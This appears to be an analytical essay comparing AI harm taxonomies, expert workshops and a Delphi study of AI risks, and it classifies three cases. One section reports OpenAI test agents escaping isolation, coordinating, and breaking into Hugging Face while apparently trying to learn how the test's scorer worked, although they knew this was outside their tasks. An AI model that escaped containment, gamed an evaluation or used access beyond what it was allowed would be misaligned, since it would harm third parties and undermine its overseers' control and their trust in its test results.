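The great advantage of workshops over incident databases is that participants can warn developers about harms before anyone suffers them. DeepMind's researchers wrote about overreliance on chatbots before most people had used one, and Brundage and colleagues described voice impersonation before any of the incidents that Hutiri and colleagues collected.

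The harms a workshop foresees depend heavily on who takes part. Eleven of the 36 people at the Oxford workshop came from the two institutes whose researchers chaired it, and the participant list includes nobody from a police force or a victims' organisation. The UCL workshop included police but was mostly British. Mun and colleagues found that their participants seldom mentioned environmental costs or the treatment of data workers, both of which experts had discussed. Including a few data labellers might have filled that gap, but recruiting another 300 Americans from the same platform probably would not have.

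Participants also remember whatever is vivid or recent. During the UCL workshop, a news story broke about a text generator that its creators considered too dangerous to release. The organisers mention the story when explaining why participants thought AI-written fake news would be easy to produce. They accept that worries at the time about elections and disinformation shaped the ranking, and that some of those worries may prove temporary. Surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. Mun and colleagues note that the wording and order of their questions could have affected the answers.

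Nobody knows whether a second group would produce the same list. The Oxford and UCL workshops both listed impersonation, tailored phishing and attack drones, but the UCL organisers had read the Oxford report, so the overlap isn't independent confirmation. Comparing the six UCL groups, which worked separately, could have tested this, but the organisers had too little data to analyse the differences in detail. A better test would be to give the same briefing to two separately recruited groups and count the harms that appear on both lists.

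Discussion can also distort the result. Each UCL group agreed on a joint rating, so one confident member could have persuaded the other four, and the published score would not show it. The organisers kept no systematic record of the discussions and describe participants' views from their own impressions. The anonymous rounds of a Delphi study are meant to stop one participant from swaying the rest.

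## The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts in their Delphi study how much harm each of the 24 risks from the MIT repository might cause by 2030, who would suffer, and who should deal with it.

### Who the experts were

The researchers recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to suggest colleagues. They also approached people through professional networks and published a form on which anyone could nominate themselves. They could track responses only for the first two methods, through which 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272, about two fifths of the panel came from the other two methods.

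Experts qualified by having either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Most met both criteria. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Three experts were from Latin America and two were from Africa. Universities employed 102 of the experts, while only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models.

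Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Many of the experts are also among the paper's 188 authors, though a core team of five designed the study and analysed the data. The authors include Simon Mylius, whose severity scale the study adapted, and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AIID. The study therefore shares both people and ideas with the incident schemes.

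### Three rounds without names

In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in writing. In October they saw how the whole group had answered, read the comments, and could change their ratings. They did the same in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Comments in a Delphi study are anonymous, so a junior researcher who might hesitate to contradict a famous professor in a meeting can judge the professor's comment only by its argument. Participants can also change their ratings without embarrassment, and anyone who has misread a definition can discover the mistake from other people's comments.

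Anonymity doesn't remove all pressure to conform, because everyone can still see what the majority thinks. Some experts resisted that pressure. One, who had rated every kind of organisation as highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Another raised governments and regulators to "highly responsible" for systems that work worse for some groups. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easier to keep those answers than to change them.

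### Spreading 100 points

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this first for "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, which were based on CSET's categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
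|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
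| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The other six areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, human and civil rights, and democratic norms. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland.

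Suppose an expert on false information gives 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. The method in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* is to multiply each level by its share of the points and add up the results:

mean severity = (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.35) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.35

A second expert who gives 65 points to substantial harm and 35 to severe harm also gets 3.35, but sees no chance of a catastrophe. For this reason, the study also reports the average percentage of points that experts gave to the catastrophic level.

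A mean score, such as 3.5, also can't be converted into an expected loss in dollars. Each level of financial loss is roughly a hundred times the one below, but the calculation counts every step as one point.

The financial scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in this gap. The researchers first set the start of the top level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

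### Five risks at the top

The five risks with the highest mean severity scored almost the same. The table's last column gives the likelihood of catastrophe if governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The figure for false information in that column comes from the trade news site PPC Land.

| Risk | Mean severity | Likelihood of catastrophe | 95% interval | With mitigations |
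|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

The intervals show how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for any error that such experts share. Even without that added uncertainty, all five intervals overlap, so the order within the table means little.

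The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the experts never estimated a combined figure and catastrophes are likely to be linked.

With mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

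Risks that started high fell the most. The researchers suggest that these risks may be easier to reduce, that work on them may already have begun, or that they had further to fall. The last explanation can't account for the difference between competitive dynamics and environmental harm. Both started at about 17%, using PPC Land's figure for environmental harm, but mitigations cut competitive dynamics to 7% and environmental harm only to 12%. The experts may think that modest policies can slow a race between developers more easily than they can reduce data centres' energy use. However, different people rated the two risks, and only 34 rated environmental harm.

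The experts probably also had different policies in mind, since the researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. One participant noticed that the ratings for overreliance had shifted by about five percentage points and wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

### Discrimination, unequal performance and privacy

None of these three long-studied harms reached the top five. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* is an interactive chart that ranks all 24 risks by mean severity or likelihood of catastrophe, as the reader chooses. The experts' comments suggest why the three scored lower than the leading risks.

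One expert on discrimination gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm, because companies and public bodies were rapidly adopting biased systems for hiring, credit and health care. The resulting mean of 3.3 is only 0.14 below the panel's average for false information, though this expert gave no points to catastrophe. An expert on privacy expected frequent large leaks but thought a catastrophe would be rare, because someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time. Both experts were confident that serious harm would happen, but their mean scores were lower than they would have been if the experts had been less sure of serious harm and thought catastrophe more likely.

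The scale also counts "clear to systemic discrimination" as only minor harm. If the bank in the loan example systematically refused women, the harm could still be rated minor. If the refusals were known to have cost the women $2 million in total, the rating would rise to substantial, because experts had to use the highest level that applied.

On unequal performance, one expert raised the kidney function formula that CSET left out of its data. The formula's harm might count for less if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance won't cover, but the survey question doesn't specify whether to compare a harm with what would have happened without AI. Two experts who agreed on all the facts could therefore give different ratings.

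### What worried the experts most

The researchers also showed every expert the whole list of risks and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%), which means that people no longer share a basic picture of the facts.

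The biggest contrast Saeri and colleagues mention is for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity. They suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own field that they had heard a lot about, or cared about something that the severity scale doesn't measure.

The comments support the second explanation. One expert feared that societies would gradually lose critical judgement as they handed decisions to AI, and that this would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. None of the ten areas of harm covers judgement, emotional dependence or mental health, so this expert could give overreliance a high severity rating only by predicting deaths, financial losses or another listed harm. Another expert did start with money when rating severity, estimating that one court filing with invented citations could easily cost $10,000.

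People can also worry most about harms that are already happening. One participant chose unequal performance as a top concern because biased systems were influencing court decisions and organ allocation. That is a good reason to act soon, even if the worst possible outcome is less extreme than a biological attack, but a regulator who used only the severity ranking would miss it.

### Who suffers and who should act

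The experts also rated seven kinds of "actor" and 14 economic sectors on five-point scales. They considered AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning people affected by AI decisions whether or not they use the systems, highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

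Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of responses were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. This is more impressive than it looks, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of a median of 5 ("extremely"), whereas ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are within one point of a median of 3 ("moderately").

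The responsibility ratings are harder to interpret, because a single rating covers an actor's duty to act, its ability to act, and its role in causing the harm. One expert objected that blaming regulators for AI fraud is like blaming judges for crime. A regulator can have a strong duty to act against fraud without having caused any of it.

The broad sector categories also hid some differences. Accommodation, food and other services received low vulnerability ratings overall, but the sector includes charities and other civil society organisations. One expert pointed out that a 2022 cyberattack exposed the Red Cross's data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including some separated from their families by war.

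### What counted as a catastrophe

The survey asked about harm over five years, and some experts reached a catastrophic outcome by adding up ordinary losses. One wrote that AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would pass $100 billion in five years without any unusual event. Another calculated that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers on $100,000 each would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), however, describes a catastrophic outcome as an event, and readers who see "catastrophic" next to "1 million deaths" will probably imagine a single disaster.

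The privacy expert seems to have had a rare, extreme event in mind instead. An average of the two kinds of answer has no single clear meaning. Because each expert gave a single set of points per risk, the results also don't show whether the 18% for power centralisation reflects fears about deaths, money or democracy.

The outcomes described at the top level also differ in severity. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, and so does "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Saeri and colleagues accept that such a lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. An expert who expects expensive cyberattacks and one who expects permanent global dictatorship could therefore both give 20 points to catastrophe.

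The scale suits some victims badly. Neither the scale nor the questions about vulnerability had a category for AI systems. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant. Yet AI welfare is one of the 24 risks that they found all stay above 5%, so at least one of those figures is hard to interpret. They also think the study probably undercounts harm to animals.

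### Why forecasters gave lower numbers

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, so the experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these. But one of these tournaments, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The Delphi study required only 1 million deaths or a large enough financial loss, so forecasters and experts who agreed about the future would still have given very different numbers.

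The different definitions may not explain the whole gap. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The Delphi panel's estimates could also be higher because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and because each panelist rated the risks they had chosen to work on. To find out how much the choice of respondents matters, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question with the same definition.

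It is less clear which way the panel's geography skewed the results. One participant argued that poorer countries are extremely vulnerable because AI resources are concentrated in richer ones. A panel with more than two Africans might have given this argument more weight.

Saeri and colleagues write that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since 2.5% would also agree with 21.5%. The forecasting question they cite is also different, as it is about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

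The Delphi study also argues that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and cites American guidelines for dams. Elsewhere, it describes 10% as only a reference level for comparing the risks. Dam engineers can inspect a wall and study past failures, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to calibrate the experts' estimates. The estimates are a good reason to investigate the leading risks urgently, but they are too uncertain to show that any risk has crossed a legal limit.

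The experts answered in late 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some might now rate dangerous capabilities higher.

### A list fixed in advance

The researchers chose the 24 risks before the first round, so the study could rank them but not discover new ones. Participants could mention a missing risk in a comment, but could not give it points or choose it as a top concern. In the UCL crime workshop, by contrast, participants could add a crime to the list and rate it.

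The researchers wanted clearly distinct categories, but the experts' comments show how much the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues quote the same expert's remark about AI tools for criminals under three risks: attacks on AI systems, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud.

The ranking also depends on how the list divides the subject. "Weapons and cyberattacks" puts malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons in one category, while damage to public knowledge is split among three: false information, loss of consensus reality, and disinformation and influence. If the last two had been one category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many picked both. It would have replaced weapons and cyberattacks as the top concern unless most of the experts who chose one had also chosen the other.

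## Three cases classified under each scheme

The way the researchers divided their list of risks partly determined whether weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest among the Delphi experts' concerns. Classifying the same case under several schemes makes such effects easier to see, because only the categories change.

The tables below classify a benefits scandal, a break-in by AI agents, and the loss of jobs to automation under four schemes: the five groups of the scoping review, the CSET framework, the AIAAIC taxonomy, and the 24 risks from the MIT repository. "Published" means that people who made or used the scheme issued the classification. "Own" means a new classification based on the scheme's definitions; no second annotator has checked it.

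### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a state contribution to childcare costs, according to an investigation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the country's data protection authority. The tax authority pays the benefit, recovers overpayments and checks that parents follow the rules. It used a risk model that treated a second nationality as a sign of possible fraud.

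Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and a disproportionate number belonged to ethnic minorities. Some had only made a small, honest mistake, such as leaving a signature off a contract. The consequences included debt, broken marriages and the removal of children from their families, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

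The AP found that the tax authority should have deleted in 2014 its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. In May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The finance ministry doesn't dispute the findings, and in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary recalled endorsing the AP's conclusions.

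| Scheme | Good fit | Disputed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups | Allocative: opportunity loss and economic loss. Interpersonal: loss of agency, privacy violation | Stereotyping; quality-of-service harm | Own |
| CSET | Financial loss; differential treatment | Whether the model is AI; whether it caused the debts | Published |
| AIAAIC | Benefits loss; discrimination; financial loss | Privacy loss | Own |
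| 24 MIT risks | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Loss of privacy | Own |

Hoffmann and Frase classify the scandal under two categories, financial loss because of the families' debts and differential treatment because the model was more likely to flag immigrants. These are separate harms, since they can fall on different people. A parent with only Dutch nationality who wrongly had to repay the benefit suffered financial loss. A parent who was flagged because of her Moroccan passport and then cleared by an official suffered only differential treatment. An analyst can therefore record one incident under both categories, but adding up the category totals would overstate the number of incidents.

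CSET's version of the framework for the AI Incident Database (AIID) excludes software that follows fixed rules, so the scandal (incident 101) qualifies only if the model did more than apply such rules. According to CSET's note on the incident, reports described the model as a "self-learning black box algorithm". If the model had only added a point for each foreign passport, the annotators would have had to exclude the case, even though the families would have suffered just as much. AIAAIC's taxonomy covers algorithms of every kind, so the case qualifies either way.

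The link between the model and the debts is also debatable. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) blames harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and ruthless recovery of benefits, as well as the algorithm. An official could have demanded repayment over a missing signature without any software. But CSET doesn't require the AI system to be the only cause, and many families might have escaped scrutiny if the model had not selected them. The published classification is therefore reasonable, though it doesn't show that the model caused all the debt.

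Under the five groups, the withdrawn benefits are an opportunity loss, because Shelby and colleagues give wrongly denied welfare as an example. The debts are an economic loss. Both are types of allocative harm, which covers only harm to historically marginalised groups. Poor families of Dutch origin probably qualify as well as immigrants, since the review mentions people who lose social services because of their class. A well-off family with one nationality that lost its benefits over a missing signature would not qualify.

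Whether this case counts as stereotyping is disputed because the model's output was a risk score, which the public never saw. Treating foreigners as more likely to cheat expresses a stereotype, and officials who read the scores may have come to believe it. Chien and Danks disagree with Corvi and colleagues about whether the score did harm before anyone believed it.

Quality-of-service harm is a poor fit, although the model also seems to have served immigrants worse. Shelby and colleagues describe these harms mostly as the experience of people who use a product that fails them, like a speaker whose phone misunderstands her accent, and the parents were not using the risk model.

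The AP punished the tax authority for breaking data protection law, but the schemes differ on whether this was a privacy harm. Shelby and colleagues' definition covers the use of personal data in a new context without the person's knowledge. AIAAIC's requires "unwarranted exposure" of someone's private life or data, which may exclude this case because the tax authority misused the data without necessarily showing it to outsiders. CSET's AIID version has no privacy category. An analyst searching for privacy cases could therefore find the scandal under one scheme and miss it under the others.

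None of the 24 MIT risks covers financial harm. If an annotator has to choose the single most relevant risk, as the repository's coders did, the best choice is unfair discrimination, and the debts go unrecorded. The AIID also has incidents classified by machine under the MIT taxonomies, separately from the reading in the table.

None of the four schemes has a category for the loss of a child or a family. Depending on the scheme, an annotator could record the removal of children as diminished well-being, trauma or a violation of human rights. But these labels also cover much smaller harms, so searching for them would not single out other cases in which an algorithm contributed to separating a family.

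### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit weaknesses in software. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so its account may miss some details.

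Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. According to Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents did obtain permission to change some of the company's software, but Hugging Face says it found no unauthorised change in anything it released.

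| Scheme | Closest fit | Disputed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups | Interpersonal: privacy violation | Whether a company can suffer the harm | Own |
| CSET | Financial loss; "other" intangible harm | Harm event or harm issue | Own |
| AIAAIC | Confidentiality loss | Damage to business operations; violence | Own |
| 24 MIT risks | Dangerous capabilities | Goals in conflict with human goals; multi-agent risks; cyberattacks and weapons | Own |

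The five groups fit this case badly. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms depend on how a system treats people because of their social group, and the agents did not choose Hugging Face because of anyone's race, gender or disability. These three groups contain 11 of the taxonomy's 20 sub-types, none of which apply here.

Privacy violation comes closest of the other nine, because the review's discussion of privacy includes security violations. But Shelby and colleagues define harms as adverse lived experiences, which a company doesn't have. Its engineers might have been under stress, and customers might worry about their data, but those are harms to people. The taxonomy would have no place for the theft of a company secret that never affected anyone personally. That is reasonable for a review that concentrates on what people and communities suffer, but a security team would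 need another scheme.

Under CSET's framework, a company can be the victim, and the link to the AI system is clear. The harm itself is less clear. Hugging Face must have spent staff time on its response, so financial loss is likely, though its disclosure gives no amount. Hoffmann and Frase mention theft of intellectual property as an intangible harm but don't give it a category, so stolen data would go under "other". In the AIID version, none of the three intangible categories fits, because the case involves no harmful content, no protected characteristic and no obvious violation of rights.

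The agents also had permission to change software. If they had used it to alter a program that many people download, the damage could have spread far beyond Hugging Face. They apparently did not, so an annotator should record that danger as a harm issue, alongside any harm event for the access itself. The agents did get into the company's systems and reach its data, so the break-in as a whole was not a near miss.

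AIAAIC has the most suitable label, confidentiality loss, which it defines as the "unauthorised sharing" of sensitive information with third parties. It is debatable, though, whether an agent that reads a file has shared it. Damage to business operations is a less certain fit, because its definition mentions cyberattacks but requires damage, disruption or destruction. The phrase "security breaches" appears under "violence/armed conflict", which covers breaches only if they result in violence.

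AIAAIC also counts only harm to third parties. Hugging Face is a third party, but any damage to OpenAI's own reputation would not count. CSET's framework has no such limit, so an annotator could record OpenAI as a second victim if its reputation suffered.

Several categories in the MIT list fit this case. "Dangerous capabilities" includes skill at breaking into computers and covers harm from systems that no human is directing towards an attack. It fits better than "Cyberattacks and weapons", which Saeri and colleagues reserve for cases where humans deliberately use AI as a tool. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, which also suggests a conflict with human goals. Hundreds of agents exchanged messages, which points to multi-agent risks too.

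This choice affects any estimate attached to the case. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe under business as usual at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities but about 17% for misaligned systems. The break-in is the same event under either label, so an official who looked up its "risk level" this way would get a figure that depends on the annotator's choice as well as the danger.

The OECD monitor explains its reasoning about the attack in two separate entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) attributes it to the agent's "malfunction and unauthorized use" and dates it to 11–13 July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) describes the same attack as misuse and malfunction and dates it to 22 July. Anyone counting entries would therefore count the attack twice. The AI Incident Database groups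 the reports under one entry, incident 1604, dated 11 July.

### Jobs lost to automation

Suppose a translation agency dismisses 12 translators and announces that a language model will do their work. Elsewhere, a freelance translator gets slightly fewer commissions every month because her clients have started using the same model. The agency's decision has a date, a named employer and 12 people a reporter can interview. The freelancer's gradual loss of work has none of these, and she may not know what is causing it.

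| Scheme | Where job loss belongs | Disputed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups | Societal: macro socio-economic harms | Allocative: economic loss | Published |
| CSET | Financial loss | Whether AI caused the loss; who the victim is | Own |
| AIAAIC | Societal and cultural: job losses | Financial: livelihood loss, earnings loss | Published |
| 24 MIT risks | Inequality and worse jobs | Devaluation of human effort | Published |

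The published entries in this table show where the schemes put job loss in general. Nobody has issued a classification of the imaginary translators.

Shelby and colleagues class technological unemployment and the devaluing of human labour as macro socio-economic harms. They note that societal harms often build up indirectly and need not come from a single incident. This category fits the freelancer, whose loss matters mainly as part of a wider change. It fits the 12 translators less well, because their economic loss was immediate. But the economic loss category again requires a marginalised group, and translators as such are not one.

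The CSET framework works the other way round. Hoffmann and Frase give loss of income as an example of tangible harm, so the 12 dismissals could count as financial loss. The annotator would still have to decide whether the agency would have kept the translators without the model. If the agency had also lost its biggest customer that month, the announcement about AI might be an excuse. An annotator would struggle to show that the freelancer lost any particular commission to AI, or even to identify her as a victim.

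AIAAIC has entries for both the societal and individual levels. At the societal level, Abercrombie and colleagues define job losses as the displacement of human jobs by a technology system, leading to effects such as unemployment, inequality and reduced consumer spending. At the individual level, a person who can no longer make a living may belong under livelihood loss, and one who earns less belongs under earnings loss. The freelancer could move from earnings loss to livelihood loss without any new event, so her classification would depend on when the annotator spoke to her.

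In the Delphi study, experts estimated that the combined category of inequality and unemployment still had an 11% chance of causing catastrophe even with mitigations. The 11% is therefore not an estimate for job loss alone. One expert expected automation to destroy jobs in some sectors while enriching the people who own and control AI systems. Another could have been thinking mainly about the distribution of wealth.

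By contrast, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* gives labour displacement as an example of a harm that its severity scale does not capture. The tracker could still rate the financial loss from the agency's dismissals if somebody reported them to the AIID. If each translator earned $50,000 a year, the loss would be $600,000 in the first year, which is "minor" on the Delphi study's scale. If a thousand agencies did the same, the total would be $600 million, which is "severe". An expert estimating the harm over five years can add up these losses, but the tracker rates each event separately and would probably never receive reports about most of the agencies.

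The experts' high rating for unemployment is therefore compatible with its near absence from the incident data. The tracker can't be used to confirm their fear, but that absence is no reason to dismiss it either. Employment figures and surveys of workers would be better evidence, although researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

### What a tick can hide

Abercrombie and colleagues compare AIAAIC's taxonomy with eight others in a table. Each row is one of AIAAIC's nine types of harm, and a tick means that a taxonomy addresses that type. The eight include taxonomies from the OECD, CSET and Microsoft, and one from Sony for speech generators.

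One column is headed "SHAS", the initials of the scoping review *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, but the reference beside it is to a different 2023 paper, on safety engineering, by several of the same researchers. This is probably a mistake, since Abercrombie and colleagues describe SHAS as a taxonomy with an emphasis on socio-technical aspects. If the column does represent the scoping review, one of its blanks doesn't match the review's text. Two blanks in the CSET column are also doubtful.

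| Taxonomy and type of harm | AIAAIC's table | Mentioned in the source? | Category of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues: psychological | Tick | Yes, as emotional harm | No |
| Shelby and colleagues: reputational | Blank | Yes | No |
| CSET: psychological | Blank | Yes | No |
| CSET: reputational | Blank | Yes | No |

Shelby and colleagues mention reputational harm twice, once under diminished health and well-being and once among the effects that can accompany false information. The first mention is in a sentence that lists physical, emotional and reputational harms for the same sub-type. AIAAIC's table nevertheless has ticks there for physical and psychological harm but not for reputational harm.

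CSET's blank for psychological harm is easier to defend. Hoffmann and Frase include psychological harm in their definition of intangible harm and say users could add it as a category. But they left it out of both their suggested categories and the AIID version, so an annotator using either would have no category for it. The blank is correct as long as a tick means that a scheme has a category for the harm, rather than that it recognises it as harm.

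Neither meaning of a tick fits the whole table. If a mention is enough for a tick, all four cells should have one. If a tick requires a separate category, none of them should, and Shelby and colleagues would lose their tick for psychological harm.

Even a correct tick is a poor guide to how much a taxonomy covers. CSET has a tick for environmental harm because part of one category covers it, while AIAAIC lists eight specific environmental harms, from electronic waste to excessive use of water. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy has a tick for financial harm, but its economic loss category is meant for marginalised groups. If a pensioner lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam, her loss might not fit that category, though it would easily fit CSET's financial loss category.

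A blank can also result from a taxonomy's scope or from the document used for its column. Sony's taxonomy covers only speech generators, so nobody would expect it to discuss mining or landfill. The OECD column is based on a 2023 survey of possible definitions, but the definition that the OECD later adopted includes harm to the environment.

The choice of rows affects the result most. AIAAIC gets nine ticks out of nine because the rows are its own categories, and any taxonomy looks complete when judged against its own list. It would do less well if the rows were the five groups of the scoping review, because it has no specific entry for a product that works worse for some people than for others. Speech recognition that misunderstands Black speakers would have to go under the broad heading of discrimination.

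### Schemes that share their sources

Abercrombie and colleagues name the taxonomies of the OECD, CSET and "SHAS" as the most similar to their own. The teams had read one another's work, and several used the same collection of incidents, so the resemblance does not show that they discovered the same harms separately.

| Scheme | Borrowed material | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Some of the sources reviewed | AIID |
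| CSET framework | About 100 incidents used to develop it | AIID |
| AIAAIC taxonomy | Earlier taxonomies reviewed for the first draft | CSET, Shelby and colleagues, and others |
| MIT tracker | Incident reports; ten original categories of harm | AIID; CSET |
| Delphi study | List of 24 risks; severity scale | Slattery and colleagues; CSET and Mylius |

The borrowing makes agreement between the lists much weaker evidence. Suppose a category of harm is a bad idea, and any team working alone has a one-in-five chance of including it by mistake. The chance that three independent teams would all include it is one in 125, so finding a category in all three lists would be good evidence that it belongs there. If the second and third teams copied the first, the chance is one in five, and their lists add no evidence.

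Real schemes fall between these extremes. Shelby and colleagues used the AIID as one source among many, so it probably had little influence on their five groups. The MIT tracker depends completely on the AIID. The Delphi study adopted an existing list of risks, so the experts' ratings are new evidence about how serious those risks are, but not about whether the list is complete.

Schemes that share sources also share the gaps in those sources. According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99% of the reports in the AIID were in English in March 2023. If newspapers in Indonesia describe a harm that the English-language press has missed, neither CSET's annotators nor the MIT tracker is likely to encounter it. Its absence from both would reflect the same gap in news coverage rather than two separate findings that the harm is rare.

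Some people also worked on several of these projects. Delaram Golpayegani co-wrote both the AIAAIC taxonomy and the Delphi study. Sean McGregor, who also co-wrote the Delphi study, edited the AIID's entry on the Dutch scandal, and CSET thanks him for his support. The AIAAIC working group thanks Jared Katzman, whose work on image tagging gave Shelby and colleagues the names of their representational sub-types. Such cooperation is normal in a small field and has made the terminology more consistent, but it also means that an assumption can pass from one scheme to the next without anyone questioning it.

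Borrowing a category can test it, because a team that applies it to new cases may find that it doesn't work. The MIT tracker now includes privacy and psychological harm, which CSET had left out of its AIID version. The tracker's team also kept CSET's other categories after using them on many more incidents, which is modest evidence that those categories are practical. The evidence would be stronger if the team had arrived at the same categories without starting from CSET's list.

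For the Dutch scandal, Hoffmann and Frase's paper and the AIID annotation both record financial loss together with an intangible harm, but both come from CSET, so it would be easy to count the same opinion twice. The AP provides more independent support for the entry on differential treatment. It investigated how the tax authority had processed people's nationality and found the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. The AP reached that conclusion under data protection law, without needing a taxonomy of AI harm.
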